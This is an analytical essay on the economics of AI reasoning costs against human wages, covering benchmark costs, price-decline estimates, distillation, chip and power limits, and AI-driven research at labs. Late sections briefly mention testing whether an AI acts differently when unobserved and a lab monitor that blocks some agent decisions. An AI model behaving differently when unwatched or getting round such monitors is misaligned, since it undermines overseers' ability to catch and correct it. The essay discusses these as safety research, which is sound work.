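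Several agent benchmarks now report costs alongside scores. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tests agents on long tasks done by typing commands into a computer. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $101 for each task it solved and $664 for each one it failed. Including the cost of failures, each solved task cost $838 with GPT-6 Astra and $19 with Tencent's Hunyuan hy4.

These averages imply that Astra solved about 47% of the tasks and hy4 about 20%. On 100 such tasks, Astra would solve 28 more than hy4 and cost about $39,000 more, or about $1,400 for each additional solution. A $120-an-hour engineer would have to need almost 12 hours per task before this saved money. If Astra could immediately identify and skip the tasks it would fail, its cost per solution would drop from $838 to about $101. For every model tested, 83% to 99% of the money went to tasks it never solved.

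Among the best models, a slightly higher score can cost much more on research tasks too. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tests long AI research and development tasks, Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 0.790, at an average cost of $89.90 per attempt. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50 per attempt. Both scores are the best of three attempts, so achieving them cost about $270 and $50. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did somewhat worse, but an attempt cost only $4.30.

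The cost of having agents work through a computer's graphical interface also rises steeply towards the limit of what they can do. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gave agents 108 long tasks based on professional work. GPT-5.5 fully completed about 14% of them, using around 37,000 output tokens per task. The results suggest that completing the rest would take disproportionately more tokens.

More spending can also buy more work at the same unit price. The agents in *AutoDataBench* (2026) write tasks for training other models, and the cost per usable task includes the rejected ones. When Kimi K3 had 180 minutes instead of the default session length, its session cost 3.4 times as much and produced about three times as many usable tasks. The cost stayed close to $12 per usable task. A lab that needs a lot of training data could keep spending at this rate without raising the hourly cost of AI labour.

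In the 2026 benchmarks, the last gains in performance often cost far more than the earlier ones, which supports Ord's description of a single model or a single date. The benchmarks don't show that hourly costs rise over time. Showing that would require human times and AI costs for the same tasks across several generations of models. METR's individual runs come closest to providing this data, and they show no rise.

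METR's review cites two other results consistent with this. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best available performance keeps getting more expensive, even as any given level of performance gets cheaper. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improve mainly by solving more tasks and solving them more reliably, and less by using fewer tokens. Total spending at the frontier can therefore rise while each hour of human-equivalent work costs no more than before.

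A company's own accounts would be a better test than any benchmark. The company would have to compare what it spends on agents, and on the people who set them up and check their work, with the salaries it no longer pays. None of these benchmarks includes that comparison.

### When the wage is a poor yardstick

An employee costs more than the wage. *AlphaEval* (2026), which tests agents on work from companies, estimates the human cost of a task by multiplying the hours it takes by the hourly wage, then by 1.3 to cover benefits such as health insurance and paid leave. If the $120 on METR's chart covers only wages, the full cost is $156 an hour. The limit for GPT-5's two-hour task would then rise from $120 to $156, still well below the $240 cost of the attempt.

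The number of hours is more uncertain. METR times skilled people who don't know the project, and says that professionals doing the same work in their own jobs would probably be faster. If a firm's regular engineer could do a 45-minute task in 15 minutes, GPT-5's hourly cost on that task would be $39 instead of $13. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

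Unreliable AI work is worth less than the human wage. If the AI succeeds half the time and each attempt costs $30 to check, an attempt at the 45-minute task saves the firm $15 on average before it pays for the AI. That is $20 per hour of human work, so an AI worker that costs $40 an hour would lose money, even though the person costs $120 an hour.

Speed can justify paying more for an agent than for a person. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they look up fewer things and often write code in one go. Suppose a website failure costs a company $5,000 an hour, a person can fix it in two hours, and an agent has a 50% chance of fixing it in 30 minutes. Starting both at once shortens the failure by 45 minutes on average, which saves $3,750. An agent attempt costing $240 would be well worth it here, but the same attempt would lose money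 on routine work.

Agents are also available at any hour and for very small jobs. A firm can't easily hire an engineer for ten minutes on a Sunday, but at $13 an hour it could buy ten minutes of AI work for about $2. However, many of the jobs that firms leave undone aren't worth a professional's wage. AI can take on these jobs only if it costs less than that wage, and sometimes much less.

When no person can do the work, there is no wage to compare with, so the buyer has to weigh the AI's cost against the value of the answer. The open problems in Epoch AI's mathematics trial cost more than $44,000 per solution. That would pay a $120-an-hour professional for about 370 hours, but hiring a mathematician for that long would not have produced a solution, since specialists had already failed to find one.

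AI labs may have the strongest reason to pay more than a human wage for AI work. METR's figure of $150 an hour corresponds to a salary of $300,000, which it considers reasonable for a junior AI researcher. If an AI worked several times faster than a human researcher and helped the lab overtake its competitors, the lab might pay $500 an hour. Copies too expensive for a tax office could then still work on AI research, though the lab's supply of chips would limit their number.

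## How fast a costly capability becomes cheap

An AI worker that costs more than a person when it is released may cost less than a person a year later. How much long reasoning weakens the copying argument therefore depends on how long the AI worker stays more expensive. The price of the best performance available at a given date is easy to confuse with the fixed-capability price, which is the lowest price at which someone can buy a given level of performance at that date.

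### The record gets dearer while the old record gets cheap

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, give an example of how the price of a given score can fall while the price of the best score rises. Suppose inference becomes ten times cheaper in a year, but a small gain over the best score takes 100 times as much inference. Last year's best score then costs a tenth of what it did, and this year's costs ten times what last year's did when it was new.

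One study calculated the cost of running models on benchmarks by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by its token prices between April 2024 and November 2025. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, a set of AIME-style contest mathematics problems, and the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year. The cost of running the best model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer.

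The estimate for the best models rests on only about five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. But while longer tasks can explain much of the rise in cost per run in METR's data, they can't explain the rise here, because the questions stayed the same and would take a person as long to answer as before. Among the best models on these benchmarks, AI did become more expensive relative to human work.

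Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the progress came from higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, scores at a constant cost improved only about half as fast as scores overall. On the mathematics and programming tests, the best scores rose 14% and 12% faster than scores at a constant cost, so a customer with a fixed budget missed little of the progress.

OpenAI's 2026 prices show both trends within a few months. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* reports that GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens in March. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model of the next family, cost $1 and $6 at its release in July, according to Artificial Analysis. By the end of the month, OpenAI had cut those prices by 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20. The newsletter Latent Space noted that Luna at maximum effort scored 51 overall, the same as GPT-5.4 at its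 extra-high setting. The price per token for that score therefore fell by a factor of 12.5 in under five months, though the cost per task may have fallen by less if Luna reasons for longer. Meanwhile, the faster version of OpenAI's most capable model became more expensive.

### Why the same result costs less each year

In its February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI accepted that a newly possible task can be expensive, but argued that it doesn't stay expensive. Ord's study of hourly costs included only models that were among the best when they came out, so it could not show how cheaply later models did the same work.

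Epoch AI's main example was FrontierMath, where the number of tokens used fell from 43 million to 5 million in eight months. The newer model's price per token was higher, so the cost fell only about threefold, or about fivefold a year. For AI in general, Epoch AI estimated that costs fall very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. If the first AI that could perfectly replicate the web interface of a complex economic model did so for $50,000, then at the tenfold rate the price would be $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

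Several developments contribute to this, either by making each token cheaper or by reducing the number of tokens.

With better data and training methods, a small model can match an older, larger one. A model with a fifth of the active parameters needs about a fifth of the computation per token.

In distillation, a lab runs an expensive model on many problems, collects its good chains of thought, and trains a cheaper model to reproduce them. The lab pays for the expensive model's long search once, and the cheaper model can then use the results.

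Developers can train models to reason more concisely. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. On long tasks, shorter reasoning also reduces the compute needed for attention.

**Better serving software** lowers the cost of running a model. With speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Other methods compress the stored results of earlier computation, or skip comparisons with most of the earlier text. Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* also mentions quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. AI now does some of this engineering. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to find work that its chips could do in advance, do in parallel or skip, and said the model had made the July price cuts possible.

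Reusing stored results can make agents much cheaper to run. Suppose an agent rereads a 100,000-token history at each of 50 steps. At Sol's input price of $5 per million tokens, that costs $25 without reuse. With reuse, it costs about $3, because OpenAI charges 25% extra to store the text the first time and 90% less each time the model rereads it.

According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), the performance per dollar of machine learning chips doubled about every two years, so the cost of an operation fell by about 30% a year. Hardware that works with less precise numbers provided a further gain of up to a factor of ten.

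Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these technical gains from the effects of competition by looking at open-weight models. Anyone can run these models, so companies can't charge much more for them than they cost to run. Among open-weight models, the price of a given score fell about 4.6-fold a year on both GPQA Diamond and the mathematics test. After they removed the effect of cheaper chips, about a threefold yearly reduction remained, which they attribute to better algorithms in a broad sense, including distillation and better training data. When they included closed models, the price on the mathematics test fell almost 12-fold a year. Part of the difference probably came from companies accepting lower profit margins.

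A lower margin makes AI work cheaper for the customer, but the lab can run more copies on the same chips only if each task takes less computation. If that computation fell threefold a year, an inference multiplier of 100 would take 4.2 years to fall to 1, while a price that fell tenfold a year would drop by a factor of 100 in two years. Davidson's GPT-4 cluster, which could support 3,000 workers at m = 100, could then support 9,000 after one year and 27,000 after two. Copies could therefore stay scarce for some time after their price had fallen below a human wage, unless the lab also obtained more chips.

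### Why estimates range from 40% a year to thirteenfold

*The Plunging Price of Thought*, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, gives a more careful estimate. They calculated the lowest cost of reaching each score at each date on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and game puzzles, counting the tokens used as well as the price per token. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that the cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. The quarterly decline was 39–43% for games and 50–52% for mathematics.

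In the most striking example, OpenAI's o3 answered 81.25% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly at about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question, 725 times cheaper. The price fell about 80-fold a year, far faster than the average for all five benchmarks.

Costs fell fastest for new capabilities. On average, the cost of achieving a given score fell by 66% a quarter just after a model first reached it and by 32% a quarter two years later, although only three of the five benchmarks showed this slowdown clearly. One possible explanation from the report, described in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, is that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up, but Emberson and Roodman didn't test this. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar difference between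 levels of performance, with the price of the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores falling 31-fold a year and that of the lowest range only 1.7-fold.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. He combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale based on many benchmarks to measure how the price per token changed for models of equal capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

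Zhu's result is consistent with the larger figures because his index covers models across the whole market, while those figures track the cheapest way to reach a given score. A customer who keeps using the same model saves even less. Zhu found that the prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year, and nearly all the improvement came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. His index also leaves out savings from shorter reasoning because it measures the price per token, not per finished task.

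The estimated speed also depends on the time window. Half of the total decline in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, when it first included cheap models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. A reader would overestimate the speed of progress by looking only at 2025, and might conclude that progress had stopped by looking only at those seven months.

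Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, which would be more useful for comparing AI with human workers. The result changed direction with the method and window:

| Method and period | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One regression for all months, April 2025 to July 2026 | up 36% a year | down 46% to up 326% |
| Seven-month windows, September 2025 to July 2026 | up 120% a year | down 15% to up 475% |
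| Thirteen-month windows, March to July 2026 | down 38% a year | down 77% to up 86% |

None of these results distinguishes a rise from a fall, and Zhu withdrew the per-task estimate that appeared in an earlier version of his paper. He had token counts only from the summer of 2026 and had to apply them to all the earlier months. In Emberson and Roodman's study, 87 models were each the cheapest way to reach some score. Zhu's data cover only 14 of them, so he could not test the study's result.

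The ARC-AGI puzzles show how quickly an extreme cost can fall. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved about 88% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a test of its high-compute setting, for which Gundlach and colleagues cite a cost of about $3,000 per task. A year later, Poetiq's runs on the harder ARC-AGI-2 cost $30 per puzzle, and in 2026 Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 both scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. These costs are for different puzzles, so they can't give an exact annual rate, but in less than two years a level of performance that had once required an extremely expensive run became normal for a commercial model.

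### Years until AI work matches a wage

If the price of a task falls by the same factor each year, we can calculate how long AI will cost more than a person. Let R be the starting cost of AI work divided by the human wage for the same work, and k the factor by which the cost falls each year. After t years the ratio is R ÷ k^t. Setting this equal to 1 gives:

years until parity = log(R) ÷ log(k)

An AI that starts at 20 times the wage reaches parity in 1.9 years at a fivefold annual decline and in 1.3 years at a tenfold decline. Other starting ratios and rates give:

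| Starting cost ÷ wage | Falls 2× a year | Falls 3× a year | Falls 5× a year | Falls 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 years | 0.6 years | 0.4 years | 0.3 years |
| 20 | 4.3 years | 2.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 1,000 | 10.0 years | 6.3 years | 4.3 years | 3.0 years |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the starting ratio of AI cost to human wage, so a much higher ratio adds relatively little time. If costs fall tenfold a year, an AI that costs 1,000 times the wage is only 1.7 years behind one that costs 20 times the wage. The rate of decline matters more. If costs only halve each year, the gap is almost six years. By Ord's reading, GPT-5's ratio on METR's two-hour tasks is 1, which would mean no delay before we count failures and checks.

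Emberson and Roodman found that the decline in cost starts fast and then slows. A fall of 66% a quarter amounts to about 75-fold a year, and a fall of 32% a quarter to less than fivefold. If the rate dropped steadily from 66% to 32% a quarter over two years, an AI that initially cost 20 times the wage would match it in just under ten months.

Long tasks matter most for replacing professionals, and their cost may fall more slowly. The five benchmarks in Emberson and Roodman's study consist of questions and puzzles, not multi-day projects. SWE-bench Verified is closer to a job, but Gundlach and colleagues had only 13 data points for their main estimate on that benchmark. They found that prices fell 4.7-fold a year, with a 90% interval from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost 50%. If the cost of long software tasks halved each year, an AI that initially cost 20 times a human's wage would take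 4.3 years to match it.

A slower rate is plausible because tokens are only part of the cost. In most runs of METR's NanoGPT trial, the bulk of the money went to experiments. Suppose a research task costs 20 times the wage, with 70% spent on experiments and 30% on tokens. If the cost of experiments falls by 30% a year and the cost of tokens by 90%, the tokens soon cost almost nothing, but the experiments alone keep the total above the wage for more than seven years. The total would fall below the wage sooner if the agent learned to run fewer experiments. If a human researcher would need the same experiments, their cost should be added to the wage before the two are compared.

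Human checking can also extend the delay, because the checker's wage doesn't fall. The 45-minute task had a $45 limit for an attempt and a check together, so a $30 check leaves $15 for the attempt. Reducing the cost of an attempt from $90, which is what a person would cost, to $15 takes another 1.1 years if the cost falls fivefold a year, or about nine months if it falls tenfold.

For the copying argument to hold, an AI must cost less than a human worker. An AI that initially costs 20 times the human wage would reach a tenth of that wage in 3.3 years if its cost fell fivefold a year, and in 2.3 years if it fell tenfold a year.

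### Moving the cost back into training

A lab can make a capability cheaper itself by using long reasoning to improve a model's answers, training a new model to give those answers directly, and then repeating the process with the new model. In an essay for Forethought, Ord calls the first two steps amplification and distillation. The lab pays for the long reasoning during training, and customers no longer pay for it on every task.

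Suppose a lab pays $10 for each long chain of thought, and a million of them are enough to train a model that produces similar answers for 10 cents each. The chains cost $10 million, and each later answer saves $9.90, so the lab recovers the money after about 1.01 million answers. The cost of discarded chains and of the training itself would raise that number. The total would still be small for a product with millions of daily users, but the lab might never recover it on a rare kind of research problem.

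DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows how far this can go. Its network looked at a position and estimated which moves a strong player would choose and who was likely to win. The training then worked as follows:

1. Two copies of the network played 25,000 games against each other. Before each move, they searched through possible continuations, consulting the network thousands of times. The search made them much stronger than the network alone.
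2. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search had favoured and the winners of the games.
3. The improved network guided the next round of searches, which produced still better moves to learn from.

After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero with search was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it could beat that version by 100 games to none. It levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games. Ord gives these Elo ratings, on a scale where a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1:

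| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| Best human players | low 3,000s |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | 3,055 |

Without any search, the final network played at about the level of a human professional, so training had moved a lot of skill from the search into the network. But adding search still raised its rating by 2,130 Elo points, which corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favor of the version with search. If language models followed the same pattern, repeated distillation might make human-level work cheap, but the best possible performance would still need long reasoning.

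Ord suggests that a lab could start with an ordinary language model such as GPT-4o, amplify it with long reasoning as in o1, and train the next model to give the final answer without the hidden steps. He doesn't know whether the process would keep working for long. The gains might level off after a few rounds, or the process might need rapidly growing models or take too much time per round. If the models had to grow, each token would cost more, and the lab would lose part of the saving.

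Go also has advantages that most work lacks. The rules determine who has won, so every game gives the network reliable feedback on its judgement. Where a computer can't check the answer, the lab would have to rely on another model's evaluation, and repeated training could reinforce that model's mistakes. A Go player can also choose a move at a glance, but an engineer has to run a program to know whether it works, and distillation can't remove that step.

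Labs can also use amplified models to write training data for the next round of pre-training. They might generate many proofs and keep the correct ones, or write several drafts of an essay, edit them and keep the best. This wouldn't need AlphaGo Zero's many repetitions, and it could help if good human-written text is running out. It would also raise the cost of training. Epoch AI has found that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year for frontier language models since 2020, according to Hindustan Times.

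### What could slow the decline

Benchmark scores may overstate how quickly useful work gets cheaper. Epoch AI warns that distilled models tend to do especially well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere, meaning they fail more often when a task differs from what they were trained on. A brittle model can be more expensive to use even if its price is much lower. Suppose a firm has tasks that cost $90 each when a person does them. A large model succeeds on 80% of them at $10 per attempt, while a distilled model succeeds on 60% at $1 per attempt. If a person redoes the failures, the average task costs $28 with the large model and $37 with the distilled one, not counting the cost of checking the models' work.

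Benchmark-specific gains might account for part of the price decline Zhu measured. He found that six of the benchmarks that anchor his capability scale behaved differently for models released in different years, possibly because newer models had seen the questions in training. When he removed those six, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the measured price decline fell from 53% to 30% a year under one standard correction for measurement error. With the method he had chosen in advance, the difference was smaller and might be due to chance. Emberson and Roodman also warn that labs may tune models for well-known tests, though they consider it indisputable that prices have fallen very fast.

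Capable models may also have a minimum size. Epoch AI thinks a model below some number of parameters is probably too small to be a good general agent, however well a lab distils it, but nobody has established where that limit lies. Once models reached it, further savings would have to come from shorter reasoning, better software and cheaper chips. If chips were the only thing still improving, at 30% a year, the cost of AI work would take more than eight years to fall from 20 times the human wage to the same level as the wage.

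## What costly reasoning implies for takeoff and the pace of deployment

Takeoff could begin either with AI labour spreading through the economy until it does most of the work, or with AI automating AI research inside a few labs. In the second case, those labs would have far better systems before most firms had changed how they work.

Costly reasoning slows the spread of AI workers through the economy more directly. At an inference multiplier of 100, Davidson's GPT-4 cluster supports 3,000 workers, or one for every 45,000 full-time workers in the United States. That is too few to notice in the employment figures, but it would be a substantial addition to frontier AI research. The lab also controls its chips, so it can keep every copy for research instead of renting any out.

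### From profit to chips to more workers

Ord notes that cheap human-level AI could pay for its own expansion, because the developer can spend its profits to run more copies. The speed of this loop depends on the cost of AI work divided by the human wage for the same work. If customers pay the full wage and the developer spends all its revenue on chip time, work that costs half the wage brings in two dollars for every dollar spent. The last column below assumes the money comes back every three months and prices stay the same.

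| Cost of AI work ÷ wage | Revenue from $1 of chip time | Workforce after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $10 | 10,000 times as large |
| 0.5 | $2 | 16 times as large |
| 0.75 | $1.33 | 3.2 times as large |
| 0.9 | $1.11 | 1.5 times as large |
| 1 | $1 | unchanged |
| 2 | $0.50 | a sixteenth as large |

If running an AI worker costs a tenth of the human wage, the developer would run out of chips to buy long before it ran out of money, because the supply of chips can't grow 10,000-fold in a year. Even at half the wage, it would have more money than it could spend on chips. Money becomes the limit once the cost passes about three-quarters of the wage, and the loop stops when the cost equals the wage.

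The loop also reduces its own profit margin. Buying many chips raises their price, and selling a lot of AI work lowers the price of that work. If AI work initially costs half the human wage to produce and sells at the full wage, a 40% rise in the price of chip time and a 30% fall in what customers pay are enough to remove the whole profit.

However, a lab can keep growing for a while without a profit. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that labs fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue. Investors who expect the cost of AI work to fall fivefold a year might well finance a workforce that costs twice the wage, since its cost would fall to the wage in about five months. They would be less willing if it cost 1,000 times the wage, or if costs had stopped falling.

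The same loop can operate across a whole economy, where higher output pays for more research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine this loop with a technological one, in which progress in one field of research helps the others. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years, meaning that growth in the model becomes infinite in finite time. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if tasks are automated fast enough. Costly reasoning could slow this automation, because a firm has little reason to automate a task while the AI costs more than the person doing it.

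### How fast the supply of chips can grow

Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. To turn this into workers, assume that the world has the equivalent of 20 million H100s. By Todd's estimate of 256 tokens a second, one H100 running a model like GPT-4 supports about 26 workers at 10 tokens a second. If every chip did nothing else, the limits would be:

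| Inference multiplier | Workers now | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 510 million | 1.7 billion | 18 billion |
| 100 | 5.1 million | 17 million | 180 million |
| 10,000 | 51,000 | 170,000 | 1.8 million |

The starting figure of 20 million chips is only an illustration. Doubling it would double every number in the table but wouldn't change the delay. At 3.3-fold annual growth, a workforce with a multiplier of 100 takes 3.9 years to reach the size that a workforce without one would have today, and a workforce with a multiplier of 10,000 takes 7.7 years. At the 2.6-fold growth in Epoch AI's later data, the delays are 4.8 and 9.6 years. If better algorithms also cut the computation per task threefold a year, the workforce grows about tenfold a year at the 3.3-fold rate, and the delays shrink to about two and four years.

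A single company can increase its compute faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 article titled "Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)". A lab with 5% of the world's chips could in principle grow 20-fold by outbidding everyone else, but only once.

The chips are already in short supply. In another article from that month, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. OpenAI likewise describes a "compute-constrained world" in which demand for its models grows faster than capacity. Memory now makes up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI. A memory shortage would especially limit long reasoning, because each stream must keep its own growing text in memory.

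Electricity sets another limit. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly 1,400 including its share of the power for servers and cooling. If it runs 26 workers, each uses about 55 watts. At a multiplier of 100, each worker needs 5.5 kilowatts, and a million of them need 5.5 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. At 10,000, a million workers would use more electricity than the whole United States does on average. More efficient chips would lower these figures, but such a workforce could not grow quickly without much more power generation.

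Local opposition can also slow data centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that developers cancelled at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026 because of pushback from residents.

### The interval before mass deployment

In his essay for Forethought, Ord suggested that a period when human-level AI exists but costs too much to use widely could be used for safety research and demonstrations to world leaders.

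Safety institutes and governments could afford to study AI workers at prices that rule out ordinary use. If AI work cost 20 times a $120 wage, or $2,400 an hour, hardly any firm would buy it. But a safety institute could buy 1,000 hours for $2.4 million, enough to test whether the system follows instructions through a long project, whether it behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved, and whether a cheaper model can catch its mistakes. For $96,000, a government could watch the system do a 40-hour project in a field its own experts know well.

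Small samples would miss rare behaviour, though. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 decisions by the company's own agents in August 2026. A sample of 10,000 such decisions would have only about a one-in-five chance of including a blocked one. The effects of millions of AI workers on wages, or on each other, would also be hard to study with a few hundred.

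The interval might be short. If the AI started at 20 times the human wage and its cost fell fivefold each year, the interval would last just under two years, and the lab could shorten it by distilling the expensive system into a cheaper one. It would begin and end at different times for different jobs. AI might undercut programmers while still far too expensive for some legal work, so there might be no date on which everyone agreed that human-level AI had arrived but had not yet spread.

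Outsiders could use the extra time only if they knew about the system. Ord warns that if labs use long reasoning mainly to train their next models, policymakers may learn less about the best systems. Meanwhile, the lab could use its copies for AI research. Mint reports that in a sample week in July 2026, about 12% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI-driven research and development went to safety work. If a lab with 3,000 human-level workers kept to that share, about 360 would work on safety and the other 2,640 would try to build a better system. High costs would give the rest of the economy more time to prepare for the current system, but perhaps not for its successor.

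### When more chips also mean better models

The expansion of an AI workforce also depends on whether a lab can still improve its models with more training. Epoch AI shows why in a short derivation. Let T be training compute, I inference compute and f(T, I) the amount of work the AI does. The derivation needs two assumptions:

1. Twice as much inference compute does twice as much work, so f(T, I) = g(T) × I, where g(T) depends only on training.
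2. A lab can divide its training compute by any number x and still get the same work done if it multiplies its inference compute by x^c. In symbols, f(T, I) = f(T ÷ x, I × x^c).

Now let x equal T, which reduces the training compute to one unit:

f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c) = g(1) × I × T^c

Since g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to I × T^c. A lab that doubles both kinds of compute multiplies its output by 2^(1 + c). Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty, so doubling both would give four times the output. Ord's rule of thumb, that ten times more inference is equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude more training, implies a c of about 1.4 and an output 5.4 times as large.

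If additional training no longer improves the model, T^c stays constant and doubling the chips only doubles the output. A multiplier of 100 is then a much longer-lasting problem. If the lab with 3,000 workers at that multiplier increases its chips 3.3-fold a year for two years, or almost 11-fold in total, it has about 33,000 workers without gains from training. If training still helps and c is 1, the new model also needs only about an eleventh of the inference compute for each task, and the lab has about 356,000 workers.

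A lab can trade training compute against inference compute over only a few orders of magnitude, but Epoch AI points out that increasing returns don't require an unlimited range. A lab that doubles both keeps the ratio between them constant, so it never has to replace nearly all of one with the other. The increasing returns must still end at some point, because if output kept growing faster than the number of chips, each token would eventually take less than one arithmetic operation to produce, which is impossible.

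Epoch AI also imagines an economy in which AI makes the chips that it runs on. A fraction q of the chip stock K trains models and the rest runs them:

growth of K = (1 − q) × K × T^c

growth of T = q × K

When c is 1, half the chips go to training, and both K and T start at 1, the chip stock becomes infinite after about 3.1 units of the model's time. If T stayed at 1, the economy would have fewer than five times its original chips by then. Neither result is a forecast, because real chip production needs factories, machinery and raw materials, and old chips wear out. But the comparison shows that most of the predicted acceleration comes from better models rather than more copies. If long reasoning has replaced training as the way to improve AI, as Ord argued, most of that acceleration disappears.

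### Agents and experiments compete for the same chips

Inside a lab, AI researchers share research compute with experiments and training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

Because experiments need so many chips, the number of AI researchers a lab can support depends less on the cost of their reasoning. For illustration, assume that every AI researcher needs ten chips for experiments, on top of the chips that run the model. On a million chips at 26 workers per chip, a lab could then support:

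| Inference multiplier | Chips to run one researcher | Researchers with no experiments | Researchers with ten chips each for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 26 million | 100,000 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 256,000 | 72,000 |
| 10,000 | 390 | 2,600 | 2,500 |

A multiplier of 100 would cut the number of AI accountants on these chips by 99%, but the number of AI researchers by only 28%, because the researchers' experiments were already using nearly all the chips. At a multiplier of 10,000, reasoning uses most of the compute in both cases.

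Real labs are more flexible than this, since researchers can plan more carefully, run smaller experiments or spend longer studying old results. Economists call this substituting labour for compute. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how far AI labs can do it, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research compute used to run coding models inside the company rose 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, but without the starting figure we can't tell whether agents now use most of that compute or very little. OpenAI cautions that such figures don't measure research progress.

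The same announcement contains better evidence on cost. OpenAI built a set of tests from real AI research tasks, such as debugging research systems and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% overall, and the smaller Terra scored 56.3% at half the price per token. Luna scored 41.9%, about the same as the previous flagship, GPT-5.5, at a fifth of its price per token. At least on these tests, cheaper models had most of the best model's ability to help with AI research.

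### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this, all self-reported. According to Mint, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic based the figure on internal records such as Slack messages, and found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

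The company was also running about 30,000 research and engineering agents at any one time in August (over 30,000, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). If each one worked around the clock at the speed and quality of a human professional, they would amount to about 126,000 worker-equivalents. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that each frontier lab's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two, which is happening by a simple count of agents.

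A count of agents doesn't measure how much faster research goes. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that staff who used Claude Mythos Preview considered themselves about four times as productive. But Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling its overall pace of progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it observed. Anthropic made that estimate about four months before it counted 30,000 agents, so it doesn't cover their effect.

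Redwood Research considers that estimate far too pessimistic. Its author guesses that overall progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, and that a 40-fold speedup would do much more. Amdahl's law, a formula for how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster, helps to locate the disagreement:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of research time that AI can shorten, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Doubling the overall speed of research takes a 40-fold speedup of labour if labour takes up 51% of the time, but only a fivefold speedup if it takes up 63%. Fairly small differences in estimates of how long research is held up by experiments and other delays can therefore change how productive the agents must be by a factor of eight.

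Staff surveys can't settle this. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

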